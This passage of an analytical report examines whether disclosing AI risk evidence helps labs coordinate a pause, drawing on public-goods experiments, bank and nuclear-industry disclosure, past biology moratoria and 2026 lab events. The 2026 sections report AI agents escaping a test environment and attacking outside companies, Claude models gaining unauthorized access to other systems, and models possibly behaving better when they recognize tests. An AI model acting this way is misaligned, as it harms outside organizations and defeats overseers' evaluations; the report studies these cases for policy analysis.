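An agreed danger line would not have the same effect as a known threshold. In the experiment, everyone lost money if the group fell short. If labs agreed to stop at a certain test score, they still wouldn't know where disaster begins, so each could reason that going slightly past the line would add very little risk. The line would help if crossing it brought a definite penalty, such as the other labs resuming work. By the same arithmetic, a fine of just over €0.20 for each chip below 16 would have made it an equilibrium for everyone in the 140–160 treatment to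 contribute enough. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend enforcement when the threshold is very uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

AI labs may be even worse off than the groups with the widest range, since those players at least knew that every value from 100 to 200 was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty was especially harmful when they didn't know the probabilities. Groups did better when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

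### A warning partway through

New information from AI evaluations usually arrives after a race has begun, when labs may already have stopped trusting each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a public warning that arrived partway through a game. The 240 participants played in groups of six. Each had $40 and could put up to $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below a threshold, participants lost 90% of the money they had kept.

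Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round 6, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132. Learning the $108–132 range increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, although not reliably. Learning the $84–156 range did not have this effect, even though it removed 70% of the original uncertainty. Labs could similarly learn a great deal from an evaluation and still be too uncertain about the danger point to change what they do.

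Hurlstone and colleagues describe two other features that helped groups when they knew the threshold. In an experiment by Tavoni and others, groups avoided catastrophe much more often if members could make non-binding pledges during the game. Milinski and others found a modest improvement when groups also had to meet an intermediate target halfway through.

### An AI race between strangers

The experiment closest to an AI race is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited participants online and had each play a company racing against one other. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever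 was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

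The null result on risk may be weak evidence of how people respond to danger. If players had to be always safe or always unsafe, either outcome would be an equilibrium at both 60% and 90% risk. But when the researchers' model lets players copy their opponent's last move, theory favors safer play at 90%.

The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing their predictions fail. The strongest was that people tended to follow their opponent. In an even race, someone who had just played safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

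The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. The association was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. The researchers caution against reading any of these associations as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

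Players could see each other's progress, risk and last move throughout, so the experiment can't compare openness with secrecy. They also had no shared catastrophe to avoid, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is most useful for thinking about a pause because it suggests that labs may copy what they see their rivals do. Restraint could then spread as well as recklessness, if rivals can see it.

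### AI agents as players

Researchers have also begun to run such games with AI agents. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language models that receive corrupted public information in games where cooperation succeeds only if enough of them take part. It records each agent's actual choice separately from the action reported to later agents, so that a false report of defection does not count as a defection. The paper warns that global games do not establish how language models form beliefs about each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk dilemma, the same general kind of game that Hurlstone and colleagues ran with people.

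Results from AI agents would be most relevant to labs that used models to advise on or monitor a pause. They are a poor substitute for evidence about executives, partly because a model's training data may include descriptions of the game.

### From students to companies

Students playing for about €20 don't face the same pressures as a company with billions of dollars at stake. A lab's decision may also have to go through executives, a board and lawyers, so the lab can't change course as easily as a student can between rounds. Repeated contact is less of a problem for the comparison, because Szkup and Trevino's students kept the same partner throughout, and a check with new partners every round found similar thresholds when signals were accurate.

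Labs might reason more carefully than students, since they can pay people to think about how their rivals will read a report. They could therefore overreact to public signals more than Cornand and Heinemann's participants did, and they might be less prone to the misplaced confidence in a partner that helped Szkup and Trevino's pairs. Findings that depend on people's limited reasoning are less likely to carry over than Barrett and Dannenberg's, which follow from the players' incentives, since a well-advised board would have the same reason as a student not to pay €1 for a chip worth €0.80.

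In the experiments with people, the researchers also controlled the information and usually told players how accurate it was, so no player could hide an alarming result, exaggerate one to slow a rival down, or choose whom to tell. The results are therefore more relevant to reports from a trusted independent evaluator than to warnings from a competitor.

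## Other industries: disclosure, private sharing and past moratoria

Banks, nuclear power companies and biologists have all had to decide how to share bad news when the stakes were high. In each field, one member's failure could hurt all the others, though none faced quite the same choice as AI labs. The fields differed in how the news reached people.

### Banks that stopped publishing their accounts

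A lab in a pause is in a similar position to a bank depositor. Leaving money in a bank is safe as long as other depositors do the same, but if enough of them withdraw, even a sound bank can fail.

In the nineteenth century, New York's banks settled payments with each other through a clearing house that they ran themselves. It normally published each member's accounts, but during panics it published only the total for all members, as Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman describe in *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018). It also issued loan certificates, which members could use instead of cash to pay each other, and the members shared any losses on them. Depositors could no longer tell which bank was weakest, and had some reason to think that the others would support it.

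Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, credit the clearing house with stopping runs on some of its members, but knew of no study that had measured the effect of such secrecy. They measured it in New York, where the state regulator suspended the publication of state banks' accounts after the nationwide bank holiday of March 1933. The suspension lasted until 1935, but the federal regulator soon made national banks in the state publish theirs again. Both kinds of bank lost deposits in 1933, but state banks ended up with about 4% more than if they had fared like national banks. In New Jersey, they found no significant difference between state and national banks.

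The public couldn't see the accounts, but bankers could still find them in a directory sold by subscription, so the comparison is between private sharing and publication. The 4% may overstate the benefit of secrecy, because some depositors may have moved their money from national banks to state banks. If so, part of the state banks' gain was the national banks' loss.

The difference disappeared in 1934, when federal deposit insurance began. Insured depositors had little reason to study a bank's accounts, even when they could see them.

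The information in this case was about how close each bank was to failing, and the depositors were the ones who could defect. Silence suited the regulator because depositors who hear nothing usually leave their money where it is. Without news, labs usually continue development, so secrecy is much less likely to start a pause, though it might help maintain one that had already begun. For example, an auditor could confirm that every lab was within an agreed limit without revealing which was closest to it.

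### The 2009 stress test and the promise behind it

US regulators took the opposite approach in 2009, when investors doubted whether the largest banks could survive the recession. The regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose if the economy got worse, and published the results on May 7. According to Clark and Ryu, in *CCAR and Stress Testing as Complementary Supervisory Tools*, supervisors had never before released such information bank by bank. Ten banks needed more capital. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, put the total at $185 billion, of which the banks still had to raise $75 billion.

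In a statement the day before, *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues, 2009), the government had given banks that fell short until June 8 to write a plan and until November 9 to carry it out. The Treasury would supply capital to those that could not raise it privately, on terms that encouraged them to replace it with private money later. Schuermann (2016), in *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime*, reports that only one bank, GMAC, had to use this backstop. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) reports in a circular that the ten banks increased their common equity by more than $77 billion.

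The effect of the published results is hard to separate from that of the promise. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, tried to do so by looking at share prices around each announcement. Prices barely reacted when the government announced the test in early February. The weaker banks' shares rose later that month, when Bernanke told Congress that the test would not be a basis for nationalizing banks and the Treasury explained the terms of its support. The cost of insuring those banks' debt also fell sharply. Investors had largely worked out which banks were weak, and the promise reassured them more than two months before any bank's results came out.

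Investors learned from the results how much capital each bank lacked. Peristiani and colleagues found that share prices did worse at banks with larger shortfalls, after allowing for what investors seemed to expect. But Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014), in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, found that the results had no effect on share prices in 2009, although the cost of insuring banks' debt fell.

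In a later speech, Bernanke called the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" and gave much of the credit to disclosure (Federal Reserve, 2013). A more recent speech says the backstop played a big role (Federal Reserve, 2025).

Europe published stress tests in 2010 and 2011 with much less success. The 2010 test found that none of the four Irish banks it covered needed capital. A few months later, a national test found that Ireland's four largest banks needed €24 billion. The 2011 test did not require any of 25 Spanish banks to raise capital, but the next year a separate test found a shortfall of €57 billion. Acharya (2014) attributes the 2011 test's lack of credibility largely to the absence of a clear plan for recapitalizing banks that failed it.

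Besides lacking that promise, the European tests were too optimistic about how much banks would earn in a recession. Schuermann attributes the gap between the early and later results partly to the later use of independent models. But he also argues that supervisors without a credible backstop may be reluctant to run a harsh test, because they would have no way to deal with a bad result. A government with no plan for a failed AI evaluation might likewise prefer an evaluation that labs are likely to pass.

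For AI labs, the nearest equivalent of the Treasury's promise would be a government promise to compensate any lab that pauses alone. In the original two-lab game, if one lab races, the other gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. If the promised compensation were worth more than 1, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. Both would pause, and the government would pay nothing. The same promise would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where continuing alone is worth 4. One lab would collect the payment while the other continued.

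The test also had advantages that an AI evaluator would lack. The regulators could compel every large bank to take part and already had access to the banks' confidential data. Only investors and lenders could defect. The published figures showed each bank's weakness and, by November, whether it had fixed the problem, but gave competitors no new technology to pursue.

### How nuclear operators press each other

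US nuclear operators chose to share bad news mainly among themselves. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on a presidential panel's recommendation, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. The operators realized that an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The title of Rees's history of the industry's reforms, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

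INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies, then rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are not published, but the companies' chief executives see them at an annual meeting. This makes a bad rating common knowledge among them, and harder to ignore than a private letter would be.

A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums as well as cause embarrassment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. Slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, list an "ultimatum" of mandatory membership among the reasons INPO worked, along with a shared crisis and a single strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power.

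Peer pressure helped to remove the people in charge of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but only after the regulator had closed it. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left.

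The GAO, which audits government programs for Congress, reported in 1991 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had access to INPO's evaluations. The GAO found no evidence that the commission used them in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the commission did not send out a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's leaders gave the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill a similar account. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also describes a long improvement in safety and reliability, but lists INPO as only one cause, alongside a strong regulator and the companies' own safety culture. NEI represents the industry, so it has an interest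 in a favorable account.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from private ratings, because every US operator belongs to INPO, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. The system has also missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the large cavity that acid had eaten into the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found it in 2002.

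INPO mainly shares information about whether each member meets agreed standards, and warnings about dangers that other plants may have. An operator could defect by cutting corners, but it had little to gain from learning that another plant was badly run. When INPO began, most US utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, and foreign operators could not take their customers either.

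AI labs may also be hostages of each other, since a disaster caused by one could lead to strict rules for all. But they compete directly for customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival lab could learn secrets far more valuable than a utility's maintenance records. A club of labs could copy INPO's ratings and its meeting of chief executives more safely than its exchange of engineers. It would also need the backing of a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar body for oil companies, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

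### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have twice stopped dangerous work by publishing a letter. In their July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

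The letter was more convincing than a statement by a chief executive at Davos because the signatories gave something up. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the leading method for this work, and Berg had already put off one of his own experiments. The signatories were also open about having no evidence that the experiments would cause harm, only reasons to think that they might. The main methods were already public, so rivals could learn little from the warning about the signatories' progress.

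Nobody inspected laboratories to see whether they had stopped. But the field was small, researchers knew what their colleagues were working on, and they wanted to publish their results. They also depended on each other for materials. Cohen supplied a widely used plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) only to recipients who agreed not to use it for the hazardous experiments.

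The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the risk, though they wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

According to Berg, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, but his claim can only cover research that others could see. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly building a program to apply the new genetics to weapons, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). It is unclear whether the Soviet program did any of the postponed experiments during those seven months, and the other participants would have had no way to tell.

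Commercial pressure was only beginning during the moratorium. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, but most researchers worked at public institutions or universities. By 1977, several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the story became public only when *Science* reported it that September. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well once so many scientists worked for companies.

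### The H5N1 pause

The second moratorium began after researchers had already produced the most alarming results. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. On January 20, 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, signed a letter announcing a 60-day pause on work that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. The signatures made it common knowledge who had joined.

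As with the warning about Mythos Preview, the evidence of danger was also evidence of progress. Anyone who wanted to check how the virus had become transmissible needed to see the mutations, but the same information might help someone make the virus. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended publishing the two papers without the details, which the government would share with those who had a legitimate need for them. This would have been a form of club sharing. But experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set up such a system quickly, partly because it was unclear who should have access and who would decide. The board changed its advice in March, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

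The pause lasted just over a year instead of 60 days. Again there were no inspectors, but the work required expensive high-security laboratories and usually public money, so most teams would have found it hard to continue unnoticed. The two leading teams also had less to lose than a lab that stops halfway through a race, because they had already done the experiments that made them famous. Other researchers could have broken the pause to catch up, but no company was waiting to sell the result.

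The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, but only for countries that had set conditions for continuing the work. Researchers in the United States, or with US funding, had to wait for the government's new rules. For flu researchers, a late restart mainly delayed publication. An AI lab that had to wait while its foreign rivals resumed training could lose its lead, so it would have reason to ask how a pause would end before agreeing to join.

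## The AI record: what was disclosed in 2026 and what rivals did

Other well-equipped laboratories could have repeated the flu experiments of 2011, but AI labs usually can't repeat each other's evaluations because they have no access to rivals' unreleased models. In 2026, they learned about each other mostly from what each lab chose to publish.

### How good the signals were

Labs that get tests from the same supplier may share its mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests, all built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. If other labs used the same partner's tests, their results could contain the same error, and agreement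 between labs would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

A lab may also overlook its own results. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, which had happened in January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews labs' safety claims. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the theoretical models, a lab sees its private signal as soon as it runs the test, but Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident.

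Published results also lag behind the models that matter most for a pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the models the company had on July 15. The most capable was an internal model, Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. METR published its reviews of the report on October 20 and November 5, more than three months after the cutoff. According to Amodei, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait for outside reviews could therefore have been as long as the lead that a rival was worried about.

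Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, evaluations will make them look safer than they are. Labs with similar methods would share this error, so pooling their results would not remove it.

For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld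 from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rival that had read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. Readers can learn the direction of the bias from the review but not its size, because the examples remain secret, so they can't fully correct for it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its feedback.

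Anthropic redacted much more from a second METR study, which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is the fear of pursuit that Ding models. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so rivals got a verdict without most of the strongest evidence for it. In theory, a verdict can coordinate labs better than a full score if they trust it. But here rivals had to trust METR's judgment on a question that METR found hard. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

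Anthropic's early-warning threshold did not give a clear signal either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a reviewer with access to private data can't tell whether models have crossed a threshold, rivals are unlikely to agree that they have. Anthropic had also recently updated its threshold for automated AI research.

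Despite these problems, publication may be the best channel labs have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs learn about each other's work mainly through publication, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's July security incident, adds that a private program for sharing evidence between labs has been tried and is very hard in practice. Lab researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports, but these usually lack the detail needed to copy a safety method. If Cotra is right, club sharing is a less practical alternative to publication than it looks in the theory.

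### From April to August

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. The program had been running since February, so OpenAI may have planned the expansion anyway. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. The expansion also gave defenders more access, which is different from speeding up research.

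The evidence of a reaction is better in mathematics. According to OpenAI's account, which Ding cites, the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A safety warning conveys both progress and danger, while these rumors conveyed only progress. Still, the episode shows how quickly a lab can redirect its research when it hears that someone else may be ahead.

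On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, according to Axios. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Rivals could take that figure as a warning or as a sign of how fast Anthropic could now work.

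On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and attacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its own incidents.

That month, 1,171 employees of AI companies also signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

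Like the flu researchers' letter of 2012, the statement publicly identified its supporters. But the flu researchers had promised to stop their own work, while the AI employees asked a government to act and pointed out that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. The labs could learn from the statement that many people at their rivals were worried, but not whether any rival would pause.

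OpenAI slowed some of its work in August. On August 7, it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, its next model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Astra results and the July attack as signs of growing risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The article also reported that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller runs continued.

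OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its own incident and test results, and did not make it conditional on a rival slowing down too. This fits the part of the theory in which a private signal is alarming enough for a lab to pause whatever the others do. But the slowdown was partial, and Astra was out by the end of September, when QbitAI reported Astra's record score on a hard mathematics benchmark.

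### Nine hours in September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of his rivals' replies. At 11 a.m., Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

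In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the July attack. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and urged every frontier lab to act as if the attack had happened to it.

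The essay may have moved all four leaders at once by creating common knowledge. It contained little new evidence of danger, since OpenAI had disclosed the attack 53 days earlier. But the cook's announcement also gave the diners with messy faces no new information about the sauce, and it still changed what they did. Musk's reply was the most informative, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

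The other leaders' replies were less surprising because Hassabis had backed a joint pause in January and Altman had spoken in July of a need to pace development. Altman had also said in an interview the day before the essay appeared that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

A pause also requires more common knowledge than the labs had, because each lab has to be confident that the others will actually stop. None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes named a model, a date or a limit on computing power. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

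The other reading is that the companies gave up nothing by making the statements. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the midterm elections. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

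Sacks's challenge is a useful test because a lab would not meet it merely for show. Amodei had already promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such access could make a slowdown easier to verify, but a lab can grant it without slowing down.

### What the labs did next

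The table compares the slowing that each lab has announced with its model launches. It does not list every launch.

| Lab | Slowing announced since September 12 | Models, September to December |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Start of next model's pretraining moved from November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched on November 9 |
| **OpenAI** | Training and evaluation of its strongest model paused in September (announced November 30) | GPT-6 Astra out by the end of September, GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November |
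| **Google** | None known | Four models in seven weeks, the last on November 18 |
| **SpaceX** | None known | Grok 4.8 still unreleased on November 10 |

Anthropic has given the most detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) describes voluntary steps the company has taken. The main one was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

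Another measure was a trial 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei saw this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

If American labs are three months apart, a six-week delay would erase about half of Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic had strengthened its position three weeks earlier by launching Claude Fable 5.2, which by the company's own figures completed 41.3% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. A delay probably hurts a lab least just after a strong release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused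 the general release of new advanced models.

The delay should also be weighed against Anthropic's faster pace of improvement. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company could stop all research for six weeks and still make 77% more progress over a year than in the year before. The actual delay affects only the next model's pretraining, so it probably slows progress less than that.

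OpenAI's September pause is harder to assess. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest model so that it could do safety work, and that OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage as real. It's unclear whether the pause began before or after Amodei's essay.

OpenAI announced the pause on November 30, two to three months after it happened. Unless OpenAI told its rivals privately, they could not respond by slowing down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, long delays like this can keep both firms racing. OpenAI apparently paused anyway, but disclosed it too late to reassure its rivals.

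Google seems to have kept releasing models rapidly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted that model, released on November 18, as Google's fourth in seven weeks. All four came out after Hassabis's endorsement, though one, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first open only to selected users. The releases do not prove that Google ignored the endorsement, because much of the models' training may have happened before September 12, and a lab can release models more often without making faster progress.

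Musk had agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, but his comments two months later sound more like an attempt to catch up. The International Business Times UK reported that on November 10 he said Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.

Sacks's charge therefore looks too strong for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic announced its delay four weeks after the midterms, too late to be an election stunt. The charge fits Google and SpaceX better so far. The common-knowledge reading also has limited support, because the two labs that acted began slowing before September 12. OpenAI had paused training in the summer, and Anthropic had apparently already reported slowing its reinforcement learning, since Amodei's September essay links to the announcement that Cotra cites for this.

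All the evidence of slowing comes from the labs' own accounts of delayed training. Nobody seems to have published a measurement showing that AI capabilities grew more slowly after September 12. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic's position is now closer to a managed slowdown than to the coordinated pause it raised in June.

### Why timing is weak evidence

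Several of these events came close together, but the timing does not by itself show that each was a response to the one before. On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint essay. In it, they called on AI companies to set common safety standards and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to 爱范儿's Chinese technology report *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

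The two executives probably didn't write their essay in the few hours after Amodei's appeared. The labs may have talked beforehand, or both may have wanted to influence the same debate in Washington, where power was about to shift after the midterms. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The September statements had several possible causes besides the essay. ABC News notes that they came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. Congress was under pressure to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a mandatory pause. Any of these could have prompted all four leaders to speak, even if no leader had influenced another.

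Labs plan training and releases months ahead and rarely publish their plans, so outsiders can't tell whether a disclosure changed them. An outside body could tell if it had recorded training schedules in advance.

People's own accounts of their reasons are more useful than dates. Amodei names the attack that OpenAI disclosed as one of two reasons for wanting a slowdown. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of one lab's bad news changing a rival leader's stated position. It is weaker evidence about actions, because Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the November delay. OpenAI's account of its work on Navier–Stokes is at least as direct, but in that case the news made a lab speed up.

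Share prices are also hard to interpret. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have been reacting to something else. But in September, global markets dipped on the first trading day after the four leaders' statements. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes the fall to fears of a slowdown.

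### Distrust of the labs' motives

Olson reports that the unity of September 12 "quickly shattered" as critics questioned why the labs wanted to slow down. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere but the proposals would also help Anthropic's business in the long run.

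In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also accepts that Amodei believes the warnings, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion, and announced the training delay 11 days later. OpenAI postponed its listing, which gives its stated concern somewhat more weight.

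Critics also distrust the evaluators. Olson describes complaints about financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which could make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Karpf doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working at desks inside a lab that might later hire them. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which is evidence against the strongest form of this complaint.

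A lab that slows down for selfish reasons delays its work just as long as one that does so selflessly. Motives matter more for what happens next, because a lab that slows only while it suits its business will speed up again once a rival threatens its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related criticism that Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but staying ahead also encourages them to race.

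### The objection about China

Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a change of heart like that of the four American leaders, and that Sacks and others argued that an American slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and wrote in September that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American labs slow down by more than their lead.

American labs' lead over Chinese labs limits how long they can slow down without China. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-week delay by all the American labs would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size, and further delays would use up more.

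Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek an agreement with China, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder to agree on. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

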